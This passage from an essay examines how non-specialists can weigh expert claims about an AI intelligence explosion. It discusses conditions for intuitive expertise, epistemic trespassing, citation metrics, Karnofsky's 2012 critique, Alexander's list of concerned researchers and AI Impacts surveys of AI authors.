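*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and questions whether comparing rival experts reliably gives a novice a better-justified view. This pessimism seems right for the intelligence explosion as a whole, but it is less convincing for narrower questions, where a novice can also ask whether anyone has had a chance to learn the answer.

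### When expertise is possible

Experience doesn't always produce expertise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who could think of a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do, but the assessments had almost no predictive value.

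Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment has to contain regular cues to what will happen, and people need enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some of them could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, partly from signs that the medical literature had not yet described. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who make long-range political forecasts also fail the first condition.

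Feedback can also be misleading. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Kahneman and Klein, describes an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he passed on the infection and made his own predictions come true.

A novice can't rely much on a professional's confidence, because people are poor at telling their own good intuitions from bad ones. Expertise is also usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap.

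Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so nobody can have learned to recognise the signs that one is coming, and anyone's intuition about it deserves little trust. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and not all expertise is intuitive. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2130 because they have a theory that has passed many other tests. Researchers with a good enough model could predict an intelligence explosion in the same way. The existing models are far weaker, since their main equation comes from studying economies that grow by a few percent a year.

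In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, personality, thinking skills and methods. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) gives an example from weather forecasting, where accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. A novice may therefore learn more by asking how predictable something is than by looking for the best person to predict it.

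In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list of task features to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such predictions to contain some errors. The last column of the table shows how the list applies to present-day predictions of the date of an intelligence explosion.

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly | Dating an intelligence explosion |
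|---|---|---|
| The situation is static | It keeps changing | Changes with every new model |
| The judgement is about things | It is about behaviour | Both, since companies' decisions matter |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | They disagree even on definitions |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Less predictable |
| People expect some errors | They expect few errors | They expect some errors |
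| The task is repetitive | It is unique | Unique |
| Feedback is available | It is unavailable | Only on intermediate steps |
| Objective analysis is possible | Analysis is only subjective | Partly objective |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not | Splits into parts |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare | A few models exist |

Forecasters now follow Armstrong and Sotala's recommendations more often than they did in 2012. They divide the problem into parts, build models and make intermediate predictions that other people can check. This makes their reasoning easier to assess, but it doesn't give anyone practice with the event itself.

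Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken, but the experts' predicted dates were still so far apart that most of them must be badly wrong.

### Doing the work, talking about it and leaving one's field

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing and running an experiment. People with interactional expertise can discuss the work as fluently as those who do it, usually after spending years in their company. Collins acquired interactional expertise among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, specialists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a physicist, and most could not tell which were his.

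If specialists can't tell the difference from a written exchange, a novice listening to an interview probably can't either. Interactional expertise is still valuable. Patel, for example, has interviewed many AI researchers on his podcast and can explain their reasoning to outsiders. But someone who learns a field by talking to its researchers is likely to pick up their shared mistakes. In Goldman's terms, even a good interviewer who repeats the researchers' expectations adds little independent evidence that those expectations are right.

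In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne uses the title phrase for people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. The standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) describes how he promoted the health benefits of vitamin C even though medical experts denied them.

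Pauling's prizes made his medical opinions sound more authoritative than they were. To guard against this when a prediction comes from someone outside the relevant field, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the reader imagine it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist. If that makes the prediction more or less convincing, the reader is reacting to the name.

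Trespassing isn't always a mistake. According to Watson (2022), Ballantyne himself thinks it is usually, but not always, bad. Dreyfus, for example, was an outsider to AI but was right about several things its founders got wrong. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser also has to know when to defer, and to whom. This means taking specialists' opinions very seriously, which doesn't require always adopting them.

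In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a good question to ask about the intelligence explosion because the subject doesn't belong to any one field. If AI researchers claimed it as theirs, they would be claiming expertise on questions that belong to economics.

### Matching specialists to the steps of the argument

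Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the hidden assumptions in a prediction. Seeing exactly where people disagree makes it much easier to tell whose expertise is relevant. The table applies this approach to the intelligence explosion.

| Step | Who is best placed to judge it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over AI research | Machine-learning researchers | How much this speeds up the whole process |
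| Returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate | Growth economists | Which measure of research input is realistic |
| There is enough compute | Specialists in chips and data centres | How far better algorithms can reduce the need for it |
| An explosion has a certain probability by a certain date | Forecasters | Whether their models leave out something important |
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Philosophers | Whether the premises are true |

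The people best placed to judge a step in the argument can still be wrong about it. Machine-learning researchers get quick feedback on what current AI can do, but not on what AI will be able to do in two years. Experts can even misjudge their own work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They were experts at programming but had never had to measure their own productivity against a fair comparison.

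Philosophers have an easier task in one respect, because they can find a gap in an argument without predicting anything. Good's argument has a gap between the first machine and its successors, whatever happens to AI. But they can't tell from that gap whether the second machine would be a better designer.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company specialises in making training code run faster. A timer shows within minutes whether each change worked, and she has made thousands of changes, so she meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. She says AI agents now do all of her team's coding. She concludes that research will go ten times as fast and that progress will then keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

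She is an expert on what the agents can do in her team, but the tenfold figure is a claim about economics, on which she is a layperson. If coding used to take half of the team's time and people still do everything else at the old speed, the team can become at most twice as fast. Research also needs compute, so with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the overall speed-up is at most 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

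Her claim that the acceleration will sustain itself depends on *r*. She doesn't learn the value of *r* from her job, because she has worked at one company for a few years, while its staff and stock of chips were both growing.

A growth economist could correct her arithmetic but would soon need her colleagues' help. Whitfill and Wu measured compute in two ways and got opposite answers on whether labour can replace it. Which measure is better depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Machine-learning researchers can judge that much better than the economist, who is an expert on the equation but not on this crucial input.

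Nobody has had the chance to develop proven skill at judging the whole argument, so a "singularity expert" can only be an expert in Goldman's weaker sense, someone who knows the evidence on every step and what the specialists think of it. Such a person is most useful as a guide to the specialists. A good sign is that the guide says whose work each step relies on and changes position when one of those specialists finds a mistake.

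Somebody also has to combine the specialists' answers, and each specialist has to assume that the earlier steps hold. Suppose machine-learning researchers give an 80% chance that AI will take over AI research. If it does, economists give a 50% chance that returns will be high enough, and if they are, hardware specialists give a 60% chance that there will be enough compute. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%. This may be too low, because a large enough jump in research labour could cause an intelligence explosion even if returns were low. But it shows that one specialist's confidence can settle little, since the total would rise only to 30% even if the machine-learning researchers were certain.

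## Publication records and peer recognition as evidence of expertise

Someone looking for a specialist on one step of the argument will probably start with what people have published and how other specialists have received it. A novice can check both without understanding the work. Universities use the same evidence when they hire and promote, so researchers have studied how reliable it is.

### Peer review, citations and prizes

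Peer review is the basic check on academic papers. A journal editor sends a manuscript to two or more specialists, who look for mistakes, ask for changes and advise whether to publish. Their approval means they found no error serious enough to stop publication. They may still disagree with the conclusion, and they seldom repeat the experiments. Academic journals have published both Chalmers's defence of the singularity argument and Thorstad's attack on it.

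Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Authors submit papers by a deadline and often post them online as preprints at about the same time, so anyone can read them before review. Reviewers, many of whom have their own papers in the same round, score each submission. The authors get a short time to reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision, usually within a few months of the deadline.

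Machine learning conferences review papers quickly, which suits a fast-moving field, but their decisions are inconsistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, sent 882 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence about a researcher's expertise, but a long run of acceptances is much stronger evidence.

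Citation counts measure how often later papers refer to a work, whether or not those papers agree with it. For example, when Thorstad criticises Chalmers and Bostrom, he adds to both men's totals.

A researcher's citation total can also come from one famous paper. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, the physicist Hirsch (2005) proposed the h-index, which is meant to reward sustained work. A researcher has an h-index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and the rest have no more than *h*. The three researchers in the table are invented.

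| Citations to each paper | Total citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 4, 1 | 5,005 | 2 |
| 50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3, 1 | 92 | 5 |
| 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 68 | 8 |

The researcher in the middle row has an index of five because they have five papers with at least five citations each, but not six with at least six. The researcher with by far the most citations has the lowest index, which is absurd if the 5,000 citations are to a discovery that changed the field. Hirsch thought a high index was a reliable sign of accomplishment, but he acknowledged that a low one was not a reliable sign of its absence. He also warned that scientists outside the mainstream would not reach the highest values.

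Hirsch suggested rough h-index values for physicists: about 12 for a tenured post at a major American research university, 18 for a full professorship and 45 for membership of the National Academy of Sciences. These figures don't apply to other fields. Among scientists newly elected to the academy in 2005, the average was 44 in physics and astronomy but 57 in biology and medicine. Leiden Madtrics' *Halt the h-index* adds that the index favours people with long careers. Hirsch proposed correcting for this by dividing the index by the number of years since a scientist's first paper.

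Committees or existing academy members award prizes and elected fellowships by judging a discovery or a career. These honours are harder to win than citations, but they often arrive late. Hirsch found that the h-index of 49% of recent physics laureates had grown by less than one point per year, which he attributed to Nobel committees rewarding people long after their most productive period. A prize is therefore good evidence that someone once did outstanding work, but weaker evidence that they have followed a new subject closely.

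An endorsement is a named specialist's statement that an argument is sound. It is the only one of these signs of expertise that can be about the singularity claim itself. It also takes the least effort to give, so its value depends on whether the specialist examined the argument and which part they endorsed.

### How well the h-index tracks recognition

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared citation measures with awards. They ranked the 1,000 most highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) by each measure and by number of awards. They then calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

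In physics, the correlation between the h-index and awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The main change was that large collaborations now list everyone involved on every paper. The highly cited physicists in the sample averaged 952 co-authors per paper in 2019, up from 78 in 1994. Excluding people with more than 100 co-authors per paper didn't prevent the decline, so Koltun and Hafner see these collaborations as an extreme case of a wider change. Across all four fields, the correlation was 0.16 in 2019.

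Dividing each paper's citations among its authors before calculating the index raised that figure to 0.32. Under this rule, a paper with 22 authors and 220 citations gives each author 10 citations.

Even 0.32 is a weak correlation. But the sample contains only the most-cited people in each field, so the h-index may still separate an established researcher from a beginner. The study also compares one kind of recognition, citations, with another, awards. Awards go to people whom other scientists admire, and nobody has checked whether those people are better at judging a claim like the intelligence explosion.

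### Karnofsky's missing endorsements

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded and which later became MIRI. Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised both the institute's arguments and its standing. He thought an organisation making such enormous claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. Its staff also seemed to publish little. Since nobody could yet test its ideas about future AI, he wanted it to succeed at something outsiders could judge, such as a commercial product or a prestigious award.

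The institute's representatives had already named the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their biggest endorsers in an interview with GiveWell (2011). They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. Karnofsky was unimpressed by Thiel's support and by Kurzweil's, because he had seen no public statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. From watching them speak, he suspected that they disagreed with it, and he thought they might simply have liked its conferences.

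Tallinn had at least looked into the argument, but building Skype didn't make him a specialist in AI. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, he said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of AGI, had told other developers at a conference that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks worked in the right field, but we can't tell from one remark which of Yudkowsky's arguments he had checked.

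Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In a longer reply, he accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements but said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He also pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work. Karnofsky answered that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be.

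According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. Anderson would count that in the community's favour, because she asks whether people respond to criticism.

Karnofsky had assumed that every important topic has a community of experts somewhere. He took the missing endorsements to mean that those experts were ignoring the institute, probably because they had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down. He gave up the assumption that such a community always exists in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

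Karnofsky explained why at length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written while he worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it attracted much favourable attention, and the criticisms he read didn't persuade him. He concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI.

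He changed his view largely because of conversations, and the change concerned whether AI might acquire goals that conflict with people's, not whether AI progress would accelerate. But his point about silence applies to both questions. The table shows how much the absence of endorsements should matter to someone who initially gives an argument a 50% chance of being sound. The percentages in the middle columns are invented.

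| Have specialists examined the argument? | Chance that none endorses it if it is sound | Chance that none endorses it if it is unsound | Probability that it is sound, given no endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| No | 90% | 95% | 49% |

Karnofsky at first reasoned as if the top row were true, and later decided that the bottom row was closer. A novice can often tell which row applies by looking for specialists' published objections. If there are none, the specialists may not have examined the argument.

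### Alexander's list and its rivals

By 2015, well-known people such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had expressed concern about AI, and several journalists answered that real AI researchers weren't worried. Naam, who argues that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, wrote one of these articles. One of the four researchers he consulted, Michael Littman of Brown University, called "dread predictions" of computers waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic", as Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*.

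The blogger Scott Alexander replied with a list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. To qualify, a person had to work on AI and be either a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a large company. They must also have made several strong statements supporting a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. Alexander found ten living researchers and added Turing and Good. The ten included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote a textbook used by 1,200 universities, and David McAllester, who had written more than 100 publications and influenced the algorithms behind Deep Blue.

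The list refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned, because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since people could be listed without expecting one. The quotations from Russell are about the risks of succeeding at AI. Marcus Hutter expected a speed explosion but "not necessarily" an intelligence explosion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he didn't know about a singularity, though he expected things to get "really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040. Jürgen Schmidhuber was among the few who clearly predicted an intelligence explosion, within a few decades if trends continued.

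Naam's article and Alexander's each show that some distinguished people held a view, but not how common that view was, because Alexander chose people for their opinions and accused Naam and the other journalists of doing the same. Alexander also thought the two camps disagreed less than their lists suggested. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he agreed with both points.

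Lists of credentials also need checking. Alexander credits Good with inventing the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of breaking a signal into its frequencies. Good published a related method in 1958, but James Cooley and John Tukey's 1965 version became the standard.

The argument over which experts to cite continued after *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, surveyed other researchers and argued that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that the book was influential because it explained the problem, not because of its data on experts' opinions, and that Etzioni had missed this. This is a fair point about the book, but it doesn't help a reader who can't judge the explanation, so people on both sides keep citing experts.

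### The 22 authors of the 2026 paper

In September 2026, a much more distinguished group contributed to the debate. Chan's co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 award for his work on reinforcement learning. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Other co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek.

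Journalists led with the authors' standing. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, described them as "AI pioneers". The Chinese journalist Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, called the paper Hinton's first published academic work on recursive self-improvement. Hinton's prizes therefore recognise his work on neural networks rather than recursive self-improvement. That work makes him well qualified to judge whether AI could learn to do research, but it is much less relevant to whether the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate.

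The paper's figures for those returns come from Ho and Whitfill, and its evidence on compute comes from Whitfill and Wu. None of the three is an author of the paper, but Chan and colleagues thank Ho, Wu and Cunningham for feedback and conversations. Those thanks don't mean that the three endorse the result, but they are more reassuring than a Nobel prize about whether the paper describes the economic evidence correctly.

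The authors write only that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible and that much uncertainty remains. Their 22 names therefore do not support a particular date or the view that an explosion is likely. But they do show that senior scientists at competing companies, and some of the most honoured academics in the field, take the possibility seriously enough to say so in public, evidence that Karnofsky could not have found in 2012.

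The 22 names are also not fully independent evidence. Dong reports that Hinton, posting about the paper on 3 October, wrote that the idea was old but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. To the extent that Hinton relies on those researchers, his support adds little to theirs. At least 16 of the paper's first 90 references are also to works by one or more of its authors. Such self-citation is normal in a small field, but it means that a citation in the paper is often not an outsider's judgement.

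A label such as "university scientist" can be incomplete. The paper lists Dawn Song under Berkeley, but the Korean journalist Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, describes Song as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

### Twelve people by the same measures

The table lists what twelve people have published on the singularity claim separately from the recognition they have earned for other work. It leaves out h-indexes because they would mostly reflect the differences between philosophy, statistics and machine learning. The awarding bodies publish the honours and their dates.

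| Person | View of the claim | Main work on it | Recognition for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Argued for it | Chapter in the book series *Advances in Computers*, 1965 | Worked with Turing as a codebreaker and on early computers (Slate Star Codex) |
| Vinge | Expected it | Paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, 1993 | Hugo Awards for best science-fiction novel, 1993, 2000 and 2007 |
| Kurzweil | Expects it in 2045 | *The Singularity Is Near*, a book for general readers, 2005 | US National Medal of Technology, 1999 |
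| Yudkowsky | Argues for it | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a MIRI report, 2013 | No major scientific prize or elected fellowship |
| Bostrom | Considers it likely after human-level AI | *Superintelligence*, Oxford University Press, 2014 | Simulation argument, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2003 |
| Chalmers | Accepts it if nothing intervenes | Article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010 | Philosophy of mind; fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2013 |
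| Hinton | Considers it possible | Co-author of the preprint by Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Neural networks; Turing Award, 2018; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 |
| Bengio | Considers it possible | Co-author of the same preprint, 2026 | Neural networks; Turing Award, 2018 |
| Kokotajlo | Expects it soon | *AI 2027*, on its own website, 2025 | No major scientific prize or elected fellowship |
| LeCun | Doubts it | Mainly interviews and talks; journalists were citing him as a sceptic by 2015 (Slate Star Codex) | Neural networks; Turing Award, 2018 |
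| Narayanan | Doubts it | *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025 | Privacy research, including a 2008 paper on identifying people in anonymised Netflix data |
| Thorstad | Doubts it | Article in *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 | Philosophy of rationality |

The most prestigious honours are all in the last column of the table. Nobody listed has won a major scientific prize for work on the singularity claim, and the only two journal articles among the main works are by philosophers, one on each side. Thorstad has a better publication record on the claim itself than LeCun, who has far more impressive scientific honours. Which of these matters more depends on the question, because LeCun knows much more about what neural networks can learn, while Thorstad has done more to examine whether the argument's conclusion follows.

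Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for closely related work, but LeCun doesn't share the other two's concern. Someone who decides to trust Turing Award winners still has to choose between them. A two-to-one majority is hardly a consensus, especially since Hinton and Bengio signed the same paper and may not have reached their views independently.

None of the twelve is a growth economist, although much of the argument depends on the returns to research. A novice who looked for the most famous names would therefore miss the people who have done the most to estimate *r*. Karnofsky's point that the subject has no home field also helps explain the gaps in the table. No academy elects people for their work on intelligence explosions, so lacking such an honour is not evidence against anyone.

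### Work that the usual measures miss

Much of the research on the intelligence explosion has never been published in a journal. Eth and Davidson's estimate of *r* appeared on Forethought's website in March 2025, and Chan and colleagues cite it along with other reports and preprints on the feedback loop. By contrast, they cite an article in the *American Economic Review* for the older finding that ideas are getting harder to find. The newest and most relevant work has generally had the least formal review, partly because the subject changes faster than journals can publish.

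The choice of database can also change a researcher's record. For the same 4,000 people, Koltun and Hafner found 102 million citations in Scopus, which indexes selected publications, and 221 million in Google Scholar, which covers many more kinds of document. Someone who writes mainly reports and preprints may have almost no record in Scopus but a respectable one in Google Scholar, and neither database counts objections made in forum comments, however careful.

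If an engineer at an AI company finds a better way to train a model, the company may keep it secret, and the engineer gains no publication or citation. A thin public record is therefore weaker evidence of inexperience for someone at a company than for someone at a university.

Published work also over-represents people who find a claim interesting. Suppose that 10 of 100 specialists take the intelligence explosion seriously. If five of them each write a paper supporting it and three of the other 90 each publish a criticism, a reader who counts papers will find that five of the eight support a view that 90% of the specialists reject. Karnofsky first assumed that the sceptics were silent because they had strong objections. He later found that many had not thought much about the question, so a reader can't safely count silence for either side.

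### What credentials are good for

Credentials still have some use as a filter, because there are far too many confident arguments about the future of AI for a reader to examine them all. Karnofsky kept a filter even after he changed his mind. He became more willing to investigate strange ideas that no recognised expert supported, but he still refused to bet on ideas he had not investigated much.

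Credentials are also hard to fake. A single lucky paper doesn't usually lead to a Nobel prize. Of the recent physics laureates in Hirsch's sample, 84% had an h-index of at least 30, meaning that at least 30 of their papers had each been cited at least 30 times. Citing one's own work helps less than one might expect, because only citations to papers near the threshold can raise the index. Someone with an index of 20 who adds 100 citations to their most cited paper still has an index of 20.

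A long record of peer-reviewed work is also evidence of habits that carry over to a new subject. A scientist who has answered reviewers for decades has had many mistakes pointed out and has learned which claims critics will attack. That is a reason to give Hinton or Chalmers a hearing on a question outside their main work, but not to accept the answer. Linus Pauling had such a record and was still wrong about the benefits of vitamin C.

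Work can also be checked after it is published. Grace could find Armstrong and Sotala's mistake four years after they published it because their data were public. A novice can still apply Anderson's test of accountability to work published outside journals. The AI Futures Project, for example, has publicly graded its own scenario, which outweighs the lack of a journal's name.

Some credentials may soon become easier to fake. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that produced its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted one of its papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, but reviewers' time is limited at both. If AI makes passable papers easy to produce, a long publication list will be weaker evidence of skill. An endorsement will weaken less as evidence if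 it comes from a specialist who has a reputation to lose and explains which step of the argument they checked.

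## What surveys of experts find, and how the choice of experts changes it

Alexander and the journalists he answered could each find distinguished researchers who agreed with them, because they chose whom to quote. Survey researchers avoid this by asking the same questions of everyone on a list drawn up beforehand. They call the list a sampling frame, and drawing it up means deciding who counts as an expert. There is no register of experts on the intelligence explosion, so they have used conference attendance, citation counts, published papers and their own judgement to choose people, and the resulting differences between lists are part of the reason their results differ.

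### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller, with or without Bostrom, had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI. The other two were the members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

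The survey was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They then estimated the chance that machines far better than every human at most professions would follow within two years and within 30 years. The table gives the median answers.

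| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

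The groups' dates for HLMI are at most ten years apart, but they disagree far more about whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The AGI group thought this was close to certain, while the most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance. The combined figure of 75% doesn't match any group's estimate, and it depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. For the Greek association, the figures were 46% and 15%.

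Critics have made similar points. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) adds that about 68% of respondents came from the surveyors' own conferences, and that people who consider AGI a meaningful topic are more likely to answer questions about it. These are good reasons to ignore the bottom row of the table, but not the other rows. Even the AGI group gave only a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years, so none of the groups expected the step to be fast.

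Müller and Bostrom worried about the people who hadn't replied. Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. Two of them were among the most-cited authors, and these two expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues. Three answers are too few to show whether non-respondents held different views, and the 25 people who still didn't answer may well have included the firmest sceptics.

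Etzioni's rival survey, from 2016, went to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to choose whether superintelligence would arrive within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. "More than 25 years" covered both the median view of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey and a prediction of the year 3000. The two surveys could therefore seem to conflict even if their respondents agreed.

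Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered before large language models existed.

### Authors at the leading conferences

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys that ask about an intelligence explosion. It draws participants from everyone it can contact who has a recent paper at a leading machine-learning venue. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which added three conferences and a journal. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023, 2,778 took part, or 15%.

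Anyone can check who belongs on such a list, which is an advantage over a list based on the surveyors' judgement. But a student with one accepted paper counts as much as a Turing Award winner. The list also leaves out company researchers whose work is secret and most economists who study returns to research.

The survey presented an argument for an intelligence explosion that "some people" have made. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

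The median answer was "about even", or 41% to 60%, in all three editions. The full results for 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), suggest that respondents' views were less balanced than this median implies.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
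| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, 29% thought it was probably right, and about a fifth chose "about even", though some of them may have meant that they had no idea. The median only just falls in the "about even" category.

The question also combines several claims. Someone could accept the feedback loop but doubt that it would bring a tenfold acceleration in under five years. The question covers technology as a whole, so a person who expected AI software to improve explosively while medicine and manufacturing changed slowly would have to answer "unlikely", even though they expected an intelligence explosion by the usual definition.

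AI Impacts also asked two questions about what would follow HLMI, which it defined more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

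These medians have barely changed since 2016, even though AI has changed a lot. One explanation is that the questions assume HLMI already exists, so faster progress towards it needn't affect the answers. Another is that most respondents had no evidence on the size of the feedback loop, so they had no basis for changing their estimates. The survey gave each question to a random subset of respondents, and only 299 answered the one about the argument in 2023, according to the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

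The 2023 answers are now dated. Respondents gave them more than a year before Anthropic released its first coding agent, and three years before METR assessed the company. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but AI already produces such theorems. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon".

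### Nearly the same milestone, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways in its surveys. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls HLMI. Others estimated when the same would be true of every *occupation*, which it calls full automation of labour. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore how quickly anyone would adopt it.

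| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of full automation (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

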